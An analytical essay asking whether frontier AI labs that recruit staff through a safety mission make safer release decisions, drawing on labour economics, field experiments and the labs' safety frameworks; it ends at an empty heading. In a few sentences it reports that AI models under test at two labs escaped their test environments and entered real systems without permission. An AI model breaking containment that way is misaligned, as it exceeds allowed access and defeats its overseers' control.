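# Does recruiting researchers through a safety mission produce safer AI research?

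## The claim and what would test it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. A good deal of this work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several of these labs tell recruits that they will help make the technology safe by joining. The implication is that a lab staffed by people who worry about AI should test its models harder and release them more carefully than a lab staffed by people who don't.

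Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is a concrete case. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about how advanced AI might end in catastrophe. In November 2025 he left for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to work on Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he preferred its attitude to safety. He still put the chance that the kind of technology Anthropic builds destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

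So the pitch worked, at least on Carlsmith. *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile on the website of the research organisation Forethought, describes him as working on the constitution. It is much harder to tell what Anthropic does differently because he joined. Claude had a constitution before he arrived, and other people would presumably have kept writing it without him. A better constitution would be a real gain, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable model because Carlsmith, and colleagues who joined for similar reasons, thought it was dangerous.

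The labs differ in how much they stress safety when they hire. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, stresses it most. Its earlier careers page, *Join the team*, was headed "Join the team making AI safe". On the current one, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company calls itself "safety-first", hopes for a "race to the top" in which developers compete to build the safest systems, and describes its mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, it set out to build "safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which can outperform people at most economically valuable work) and made the unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in mid-2026, but *Our principles*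 (Altman, 2026), by the company's chief executive, omits the promise. It instead describes periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

Google DeepMind describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes its co-founder Demis Hassabis as advising researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose outcomes they disagreed with. Safety has been a smaller part of the pitch at Meta and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Meta talks of a personal superintelligence for everyone, and xAI says it aims to understand the universe.

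### Five links

For a safety mission to produce safer research by way of the people it recruits, five things have to happen in turn:

1. The mission attracts different people from those whom pay and interesting problems would have attracted anyway.
2. These people stay, and keep the motives they came with.
3. They gain a say in decisions about training and releasing models.
4. Their say, or the prospect of their leaving, changes some of those decisions.
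5. The changed decisions lower the risk.

Anthropic visibly tries to recruit mission-motivated staff, people who take or keep a job partly because they believe in its stated purpose. Its interviewers ask candidates what motivates them. The company also matches employees' donations of shares to charity one for one, up to a quarter of the employee's equity grant, which most benefits people who plan to give their money away. But Anthropic advertises competitive salaries and equity alongside the donation match, and a candidate who cares only about pay can quickly learn to talk about safety.

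Motives can also weaken over time. Carlsmith worried in advance about spending his days among people who share one outlook, and about owning shares that lose value when the lab does something safe and expensive. His best guess was that he would accept the equity for now and keep the question open. An Anthropic employee commented on his post that they had argued for commercially costly measures and never noticed the value of the shares affecting their thinking. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had reason to doubt.

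The mission may also change after people have joined for it. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 statement, unlike all the earlier ones, didn't mention safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability at Tufts University, took this as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit first. The change is weaker evidence of that than it seems, because the new wording, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, repeats a sentence from the 2018 charter, and OpenAI replied that its goal had stayed the same. Even so, as Ebrahim also pointed out, it is harder to hold a board accountable for safety when the mission doesn't mention it.

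Hiring worried people also doesn't give them power. Many safety researchers have no formal authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release. Even seniority may not be enough. In September 2026 Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" about AI. He added that companies keep building anyway, because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If Marks is right, people with authority share the concern, but it hasn't changed the largest decision, which is whether to build the next model.

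A changed decision may still do no good. If a lab delays a model for a month and a rival releases an equivalent one in that time, the delay protects hardly anyone. A careful lab that does well commercially may even push its rivals to hurry.

The whole chain is less likely to hold than any one of its links. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all five would hold about one time in three. They are probably not independent, because a lab that gives researchers real authority will find it easier to attract researchers who want it. A public mission can also work without any help from staff, because customers, journalists and regulators can hold a company to its word. That effect would come from having the mission, so it would not be evidence about the effect of recruiting.

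### What counts as safer practice

Safer research practice means conduct that outsiders can observe and that lowers risk. A lab tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, and delays or restricts it if the tests go badly. It keeps its published commitments, including its safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It reports incidents and admits outside evaluators. The labs have endorsed much of this list themselves. For example, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called for independent audits before release and for public standards on when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one.

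All of these measures can mislead. Testing counts for little if no result would have stopped the release. A lab short of chips may delay a model and describe the delay as caution. Vague commitments are easy to keep. OpenAI left the details of its promise to stop competing to "case-by-case agreements", and its example of a typical trigger, a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, was one no outsider could check. A simple count of reported incidents makes a candid lab look worse than one that keeps quiet about the same incidents. For example, Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed, within about a week of each other in the summer of 2026, that models under test had escaped the test environment and entered real computer systems without permission.

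A lab's conduct is most informative when the lab has to give something up. Huamani also quotes Anthropic's statement that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Any company can publish such a sentence. Evidence for it would be a particular model that the company could have released on a known date but chose to hold back while a competitor went ahead.

Counts of safety papers and safety staff are much easier to collect, but they are a poor substitute because they measure what a lab puts in rather than what it does. Using them also comes close to assuming the answer, since a lab that recruits on safety will employ more people with safety in their job titles and publish more of their work, whether or not any release changes. These titles also cover very different jobs. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* seeks someone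 to coordinate the safety measures that go out with new models. That person may make launches a good deal safer, but a headcount doesn't show whether someone in a safety post can postpone a launch or has to have the safeguards ready in time for it.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual starting point for explaining how employees without formal authority might change what their employer does is *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) by the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman argued that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside by argument, complaint or protest (voice). Management can learn from either that something is wrong, but it also learns from voice what the problem is. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment and so gives voice time to work.

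Exit and voice can support each other, since a complaint carries more weight from someone who might quit. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, the political scientist Gehlbach models this as a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Departures harm both sides, and the leaders can prevent them by choosing a different policy. Voice also has drawbacks, but it gives the members a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves.

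This could work in a lab as follows, using invented figures. Suppose two more months of testing would cost the lab $10 million, but if it releases the model at once, a group of researchers will walk out, costing it $15 million in lost work and new hires. Waiting then saves the lab $5 million. Researchers who help set policy can bargain for some of that saving, perhaps as two further weeks of tests. But if replacing the group would cost only $6 million, the lab releases the model at once and lets them leave.

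The influence of staff therefore depends on how hard they are to replace. Belfield surveyed campaigns that AI researchers and technology workers ran between 2013 and 2019, and attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. Either could weaken as labs grow and hire more widely.

Hirschman also saw that exit can do damage, and gave the example of a state school in decline. The parents who care most about education notice first and move their children to private schools. The school loses the people who would have complained most and could have said where it was failing, and it settles at the lower standard. The same could happen at a frontier lab. If the researchers who care most about safety can easily find work at a rival or a non-profit, they may be the first to leave, and the next doubtful release will meet fewer objections. On this account, easy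 exit makes a threat to leave more credible, but the organisation has less voice once people act on that threat.

Hirschman qualified the argument in 1993. He wrote that in East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving had driven those who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change. A resignation that makes headlines might likewise encourage the remaining colleagues to demand change.

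The scheme was originally about customers, and it fits employees less well. A manager has power over an employee's pay and prospects and may see criticism as disloyalty, so loyal staff sometimes keep quiet where loyal customers would complain. Carlsmith dealt with some of this before he started by agreeing with Anthropic that he could write freely about AI in his own name and would need company approval only for writing about his work there. He would treat losing that freedom as a strong reason to leave. He also said that he would not see it as his duty to speak out each time he disagreed with the company, so readers of his later essays will not know which disagreements he let pass.

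### Why proof is hard

The ideal test would assign safety missions to labs at random and compare their conduct some years later. Nobody can run that test, and comparing existing labs is a poor substitute because there are so few of them. Suppose that two of five labs recruit on safety, and that those two come first and second in a fair ranking of conduct. That is the most favourable result possible for the claim, but it would still occur by chance one time in ten.

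The labs also differ in much besides recruiting. A company's founders choose both its mission and its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that builds a public purpose into the firm, and its stockholders and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elect its board. If Anthropic delays a model, the decision might be due to the founders, the board or the staff who joined for the mission. The founders could be a common cause of mission-based recruiting and safer conduct, so the two could be correlated even if recruiting had no effect on conduct.

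When labs copy each other, comparing them understates the effect of recruiting through a safety mission. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. If Anthropic's staff prompted the other two frameworks, they improved practice at all three labs, but a comparison of the labs would show little difference.

Secrecy also makes the claim hard to test, because outsiders learn of a cancelled training run or a postponed release only if someone tells them. Staff influence is hardest to see when it works well, because managers who expect an outcry drop the plan before anyone resigns over it. The resignations that outsiders hear about mostly follow failed persuasion, so a lab with few of them may have listened to its staff or may have hired people who do not object.

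Causes can be hard to separate even when the sequence of events is public. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later took steps to pause training while they investigated that summer's break-outs. Nolan described these steps as partly a response to the concerns in the letter, but they were also an obvious reaction to the break-outs. Nobody outside the two companies can say how long the pauses would have been without the letter.

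The effect of recruiting any one person is hard to judge because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Carlsmith had not joined Anthropic, the company would have given the work to somebody else, perhaps nearly as good and just as worried about safety. Carlsmith would have done something useful elsewhere. He named the loss of that other work as a main source of his doubt about the move, and he accepted that he was adding to a concentration of safety-minded people in one company.

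Economists have avoided parts of this problem in other lines of work by running field experiments that randomly choose which applicants or workers hear about an employer's mission. These experiments are the best evidence on whom a mission attracts and how hard those people then work, because their design can separate selection effects, which come from who joins, from the effects of what the employer does to them. However, they provide no evidence about who decides on a release.

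Interviews with lab staff are relevant to the claim, but the people who talk are self-selected, many are bound by confidentiality, and it matters what they saw for themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that racing would force it to cut corners later. His resignation is good evidence of what one well-placed researcher expected, but weak evidence of anything Anthropic had done.

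Case histories of a single decision come closest to showing causation, if they record what management planned before staff objected and what it did afterwards. But people tend to write up the memorable cases, which may not be representative. Data on job moves cover many more people and show which labs gain and lose researchers. They don't show why researchers move, and higher pay also attracts people.

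Comparisons of labs, including published safety ratings, measure conduct directly, but there are few labs to compare, and the same factors may shape both how a lab recruits and how it behaves. Following one lab through time helps somewhat, since its founders and legal form mostly stay the same. If many of a lab's safety staff leave and its testing and release decisions don't change, the staff probably had little influence on those decisions. If its conduct gets worse, the departures may have caused the decline, or a change of direction by management may have caused both.

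## Whom a safety mission attracts and how they behave once hired

In 2005, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak of the London School of Economics published the standard economic model of workers who care about their employer's purpose. Their 2006 paper, *Sorting with Motivated Agents*, restates it for schools and teachers. The model explains why an employer would want mission-motivated staff, and when such staff work harder rather than just accepting lower pay.

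### Why motivated workers cost less

An employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the worker's effort, e, which lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the worker's payoff by e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer and, apart from pay, θ to the worker, so θ measures motivation. The employer can't observe effort or fine the worker for failing. It can only pay a fixed wage, which is zero in the simplest version of the model, and add a bonus b if the project succeeds.

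The worker gains b + θ from success, and so chooses the effort e that maximises e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b from a success and anticipates this response, so it chooses b to maximise (π − b)(b + θ). The best bonus is (π − θ)/2, which leads to effort of (π + θ)/2. These formulas hold if the employer values success more than the worker does and the worker has no good alternative. If θ is greater than π, the employer pays no bonus and the worker supplies effort θ.

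Suppose success is worth π = 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about pay (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. If the worker also cares about the mission (θ = 0.2), the bonus falls to 0.2 and effort rises to 0.4. The employer's expected gain, which is the chance of success (equal to effort) times what it keeps after the bonus, rises from 0.09 to 0.16. Even a lab that cared only about profit would therefore have a reason to advertise a mission, so the advertisement alone is weak evidence that the lab means it.

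Frontier AI researchers usually have good alternatives, which changes the result. Suppose a rival's offer would leave the worker with 0.125 after subtracting the cost of effort. The employer now has to raise the bonus until b + θ reaches 0.5, at which point the job is worth as much to the worker as the rival's offer.

| Worker's motivation (θ) | Value of best alternative | Bonus | Effort | Employer's expected gain |
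|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

When the rival also makes an offer, both workers supply the same effort, though the mission still saves the employer a good deal of money. The model therefore predicts that a mission makes researchers with several offers cost less to employ but doesn't make them work harder.

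The model also assumes that the employer can see how motivated each worker is. A real lab can't, but modest pay can partly screen for motivation. If a lab offers everyone a bonus of 0.2, the job is worth 0.02 to the unmotivated worker, who cares only about pay, and 0.08 to the motivated one. An outside offer worth 0.05 would then draw away only the unmotivated worker. If the lab raises the bonus to 0.4, the job is worth 0.08 even to the unmotivated worker, and both accept. A lab that pays as well as its rivals has therefore mostly given up this filter and needs another way to screen for motivation.

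Anthropic holds a separate culture interview, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site. The interview tests whether candidates put the safety mission first, are kind and free of ego, and can handle complex problems. Interviewers talk unsuitable candidates out of joining. Since candidates can prepare for such questions, the interview probably screens out only those who don't hide their indifference to safety.

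Missions can also sort workers between employers. Besley and Ghatak consider schools that differ only in their teaching methods, and teachers who each prefer one method. When teachers can choose, they end up in schools whose method they like and work harder there than under random assignment. If AI researchers sorted themselves similarly, cautious researchers would join the lab with a safety mission, and those who enjoy building fast would join its rivals. That lab might become more careful and the others less careful, leaving the industry as a whole no more cautious. Total caution would rise only if the mission drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the labs, as Carlsmith might have.

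### Speed and caution

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker has one task and one idea of success. Staff at a frontier lab have to build the model quickly and check it carefully, and believing in the mission could lead them to put more effort into either. A researcher who thinks the main danger is a premature release will put extra effort into testing. Another may think the world is safer if a careful lab stays ahead, and will put that effort into the next model instead. Both would sincerely tell an interviewer that they care about safety.

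Pay also affects how people divide their effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a job has several parts, rewarding the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the rest. Their best-known example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

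Suppose an employer wants both speed and caution, but can measure speed exactly and caution not at all. Let S be the value to the employer of one more unit of speed, C the value of one more unit of caution, and k the amount of caution that each extra unit of speed displaces. The best reward per unit of speed is then S − kC, the value of the speed minus the value of the lost caution. If S and C are both 1 and k is 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 for each unit of speed. If C is 2 instead, it should pay nothing for speed, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

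Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a more extreme result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between finishing on time and taking care over details, so the homeowner can ask for some of each. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all their effort into speed. If a house built without care is worthless, the best bonus is therefore zero.

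C is the value of caution to the employer, which may be much less than its value to everyone else. If an accident would mostly harm outsiders, a profit-seeking lab has reason to reward speed generously, while a lab whose leaders take its mission seriously would reward it less. The mission could therefore make research safer by changing how the lab pays researchers, even if it attracted the same people. k can also be negative if building a model teaches researchers where it is likely to fail. Work on speed then makes caution easier, and a lab can reward speed without losing caution.

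An example with invented numbers illustrates how motivation affects researchers' choices. A lab pays 0.3 for each unit of speed and can't reward caution, and researchers can switch effort freely between the two. Someone who values each unit of caution at 0.2 still puts all their effort into speed, while someone who values it at 0.4 puts everything into caution. A third researcher believes that a careful lab must lead, and so values each unit of speed at 0.2 in addition to the pay. This researcher gets 0.5 from each unit of speed and is harder to persuade to slow down than a colleague who cares only about money and gets 0.3. Real people don't switch so abruptly, but the example shows why a lab could succeed in recruiting people who care about safety and get faster research as a result.

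Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks into different jobs. A lab that followed this advice would give its product staff launch targets and its safety staff a fixed salary. The disadvantage is that the people who build the model would no longer be responsible for questioning it. Another theoretical paper, *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011), finds that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from neglecting tasks that earn little reward, and that they have less need to do so when workers have moral standards of their own. On this account, a lab with mission-motivated staff could let the same researchers build a model and test it.

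### Who answers the advertisement

These models assume that motivated workers exist and respond to a mission. Economists have tested this with field experiments, in which people apply for and do real jobs without knowing they are in a study. The missions in these experiments were forms of corporate social responsibility, good works that a company does alongside its business.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry company and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities in 2016. They randomly assigned the 1,103 people who replied to receive one of four letters. Each letter offered $11 or $15 an hour, and half included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities, such as ones that helped underprivileged children get an education, and that the company served these clients at cost. The table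 shows what share of each group applied.

| Hourly wage | Neutral letter | Letter with social message |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The four-sentence message raised applications by about 25 per cent. Hedblom and colleagues call this comparable to the effect of a 36 per cent wage increase, which slightly overstates it. In their more detailed figures, a wage increase of that size, from $11 to $15 an hour, raised applications by about 32 per cent. The message therefore had about three-quarters of the effect of the extra $4 an hour, which is still large given that it cost nothing to write.

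The company then hired 170 applicants at random from the four groups. They worked from home for up to ten days, examining street photographs and recording details such as litter, potholes and the condition of buildings. Workers who had received the social message spent about 15 per cent less time on each photograph than those who had received the neutral letter, and were about 4 per cent more accurate. These estimates come from a statistical model that separates lasting differences between workers from learning and day-to-day variation. Good pay and the social message had a greater benefit together than their separate effects would suggest. This is encouraging for labs that offer both, because it is evidence against the worry that high pay weakens the effect of a mission.

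The experiment also tested how a mission affects people after they are hired. On alternate days, each worker saw an on-screen notice that the day's client was a charity. On those days workers spent 24 per cent less time on each photograph and cut the idle time between photographs by over 40 per cent. Their accuracy didn't improve, and may have dropped by about half a percentage point. Their hourly wage rewarded neither speed nor accuracy, so they could have used their extra motivation to check their answers more carefully, but they worked faster instead.

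Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the choice between speed and caution, but it isn't very close. A mistake about a pothole harms nobody, and the charity notice, unlike a safety mission, didn't ask for care. The measure of accuracy is also a poor fit. Hedblom and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among workers who saw the same photograph, which is sensible for data entry but would mark down the only person who spotted a problem.

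People who like working for an employer with a social purpose should accept lower pay for it. Burbano (2016) tested this twice in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*. The first experiment used 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs. Most of them read about the employer's donations to charity, and a control group didn't. All then stated the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. The employer picked a payment at random, and only workers who had said they would accept it could do the task, so it was in their interest to answer truthfully. The control group asked for 15.8 cents on average, and those who read the message asked for 14.0. This difference of roughly 12 per cent was only marginally significant, but it was much larger among the workers with the best records. Without the message,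 they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that gap.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up, and half of them read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Bids from this group averaged $73, 44 per cent less than the control group's $131. A few very high bids account for part of the $58 gap, which shrank to around $30 when Burbano removed the extreme bids. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so its social content may not explain the whole difference.

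In Burbano's first experiment, the workers who asked for less pay tended to be those who took the employer's donations as a sign that it was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. Feeling good about working for a generous company made no clear difference. These are correlations from a survey after the task, but they suggest that a mission might attract people who don't share it, since even an entirely selfish worker wants an employer who keeps promises. A safety mission could bring a lab more and better applicants by making it look like a decent place to work, but those applicants may not care much about AI safety.

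### Honesty and moral licensing

Safety work depends on people doing checks that nobody else will repeat and reporting truthfully what they did. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, tested this kind of honesty in an experiment, though with much lower stakes. They hired 697 workers on Mechanical Turk to make five market-research calls for an eyewear company, leave a voicemail if nobody answered, and report what happened. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned all five numbers and made sure nobody picked up.

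After accepting the job, each worker read one of two descriptions of the company. In one, the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold. In the other, it gave customers a second pair free. Half of the workers also had to sign an honour code pledging to report their calls accurately. Since the workers had already taken the job, any difference had to come from how the description affected them, not from who applied.

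About 45 per cent of the workers reported making all five calls without attempting any, and the average worker falsely reported 2.5 voicemails. Workers at the charitable company falsely reported 0.37 fewer. Used alone, the social message reduced false reports by 0.65 voicemails, about a quarter of the average, and the honour code reduced them by 0.54. Using both added little. Neither measure reduced a worse form of lying, in which workers invented survey answers to claim a bonus. Burbano and Chiles suggest that some people will cheat in this way whatever their employer does.

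They also asked about 200 full-time American employees how they would behave in the same job. The message was associated with a lower stated likelihood of lying among those who agreed that the charitable company was doing good, but a higher one, by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, among those who didn't. The job was imaginary, and people who expected to lie may have been more inclined to think badly of the company. But if the pattern is real, a lab whose staff have stopped believing in its mission could be worse off than a lab that never had one.

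Momeni and List, one of the economists behind the data-entry company, found the opposite in another experiment on Mechanical Turk, which they circulated in 2017 and published in 2021. Their social message made workers more likely to shirk. They explain this by moral licensing. In their account, people who feel they have done something good tend to allow themselves something bad, so workers who see the job as a good deed feel free to do it badly.

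Burbano and Chiles dispute how far this result applies, arguing that it depended on the wording of the employer's message. The employer promised a donation to UNICEF's education programs, and the main results were statistically significant only when the message gave workers a share of the credit by saying the money came "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Their objection is reasonable but not decisive, because a significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another don't prove that the two groups differ.

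The two experiments used different messages and measured different kinds of misconduct, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Both can be right if people behave better towards an employer they think is good, and worse when they think they have already been good themselves. In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, workers who said they volunteered for charities falsely reported more calls, which is some evidence for the second effect. But as Burbano and Chiles point out, those workers may have exaggerated their volunteering too.

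When labs recruit, they tend to credit employees with doing good. Anthropic used to invite applicants to "join the team making AI safe," which presented taking the job as a good deed. In that respect the invitation was closer to the wording that List and Momeni found harmful than to a company's report on its charitable giving. Burbano and Chiles name matched donations as another practice that might lead to moral licensing, and Anthropic matches its employees' donations of shares. Nobody in either experiment worked on anything dangerous, so these similarities are only a reason to look for the effect at labs. A researcher might, for example, go along with a rushed test because they see their lab as the safe one.

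The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) makes a similar charge against Anthropic as a whole. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. This is a commentator's reading of a company's motives, so it carries much less weight than an experiment. A company convinced that it was the safest developer would also have an honest reason to want to grow, and it is hard for outsiders to tell that motive from the one Thompson describes.

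### From data entry to frontier research

The finding most likely to apply to AI safety is that a mission attracts applicants, including good ones. The effect appeared in experiments on three websites, in applications as well as wage demands, and in Burbano's first experiment it was strongest among the workers with the best records. It should be stronger for safety researchers, who work on their cause every day, because the employers in the experiments had only a weak connection to theirs.

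The sizes of these effects are little guide to how much pay an AI researcher would give up. Workers on Mechanical Turk gave up about two cents, while twelve per cent of a $500,000 salary would be $60,000 a year. The experiments also compared a mission with no mission, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all offer researchers a version of the same promise. A researcher choosing between them already knows far more about each than four sentences in a letter could add, and the choice depends on which promise the researcher believes.

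These jobs were also short, lasting ten days at most, and a reminder that makes people work faster for ten days may do nothing after two years. Unlike people counting potholes at home, researchers also have colleagues, reputations and shares in the company to think about.

The most important gap is that the experimenters measured only behaviour an employer wants, such as applying for the job, working faster, asking for less pay and reporting honestly. Safer research practice sometimes requires staff to do what the employer doesn't want, such as refusing to sign off a test or asking for a month's delay. None of these workers had reason to object to what their employer was doing, so the experiments don't show whether a mission makes people more willing to object. It could easily make them less willing. Burbano and Chiles think their workers lied less because they would have felt bad about cheating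 a good employer, and someone with that feeling might also be reluctant to embarrass the employer in public.

The result on honesty is more directly useful to a lab, which relies on its staff to run tests that managers can't watch and to say when they have skipped some. If a mission that staff believe in reduces false reports by even a fraction of what Burbano and Chiles found, it improves the information behind the lab's release decisions. But the honour code they tested reduced false reports nearly as much, and a lab can introduce one without recruiting anybody new.

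### Why researchers choose a lab

Researchers' own explanations of why they changed jobs are more relevant to the question than any experiment with freelancers, but they are easier to distort. Few people who change jobs explain the decision in as much detail as Carlsmith did, and those who do are probably more thoughtful about safety than the average recruit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to put such explanations to use. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) reports that he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they chose Anthropic. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. In Hirschman's terms, this adds voice to exit, because a rival that might have blamed its pay offer learns that its safety work put people off.

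These messages are poor evidence of motives, though. The recruits give their reasons at the request of their new boss, who would like the answer to be safety. Saying "I trust your safety work less" also reflects better on a recruit than saying "they offered me better shares." The messages would be more informative if candidates gave their reasons before choosing, or to somebody with no stake in the answer.

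Money is now harder to rule out as a reason people join Anthropic. The company has listed its shares on the stock market, and Fore reports that the listing made hundreds of its people millionaires and that Amodei wants new hires to focus on more than money. A few days earlier, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a staff made up of true believers, effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers) and people hoping to profit from the listing. These groups overlap, since an effective altruist may want shares to give away.

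Taking a job at Anthropic therefore no longer shows that a person cares about safety. In 2021 Anthropic was a new company with no product, and those who joined from OpenAI left a better-known employer for an uncertain one. By late 2026 it was a public company worth about $1 trillion, according to Nolan, and people indifferent to safety also had good reason to apply. In terms of Besley and Ghatak's model, the bonus had become large enough that both kinds of worker accept. Many recent recruits may still care about safety as much as the founders did.

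## How much say safety staff have over releases

Researchers who join a lab because they worry about AI can change a release only if they have authority over it or can persuade the people who do. A decision right is formal authority to approve, delay or stop a training run or a release, and staff without one can only give advice.

Suppose a lab plans twenty releases and its safety staff would delay four of them. The chief executive would have delayed one of those anyway, and the staff persuade him or her to delay another. Their advice has changed one release, whereas a veto would have changed three. This example leaves out one advantage advisers have, which is that they often run the tests the chief executive relies on to decide.

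### Who approves a release

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists features that recur in the labs' safety frameworks, including conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. Who is in charge varies between frameworks.

At OpenAI, researchers first test a new model for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in improving AI itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, then reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may recommend approving the release, testing further or adding protections. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety framework, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", where "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief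 executive designates.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees release decisions. In an update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024, but left that September. OpenAI's safety staff therefore advise, Altman or a delegate decides, and a few board members can overrule that decision.

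In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to withholding any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and to writing down why it considers the risks of a released model acceptable. This doesn't give safety staff a vote, but it strengthens their argument because they can tell a manager that a rushed release may breach a commitment that regulators can check.

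Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, staff tested a model and reported on its capabilities to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decided whether the company could deploy the model. If they approved it, they had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before the release. Staff could also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

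The officer's role came closer than anything in OpenAI's framework to a safety post with the power to decide on releases. But in 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He already had authority as a founder, though he may well care as much about safety as anyone at the company. The staff who joined later because of the mission could advise him and complain if he broke the policy.

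Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, researchers test whether a model is approaching a "critical capability level", at which it could do severe harm without extra safeguards. If the model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and a governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The February 2025 version named three councils that might review the company's response, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. It didn't name an individual who makes the final decision, so an outsider can't tell whether one worried council member could block a release.

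People who can rewrite a release framework have more power than those who apply it. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company revised its framework so that it could consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the 2026 document, the Safety Advisory Group and the heads of safety and preparedness can propose changes, but so can the general counsel and other executives, and the legal department runs the process.

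### A veto over training

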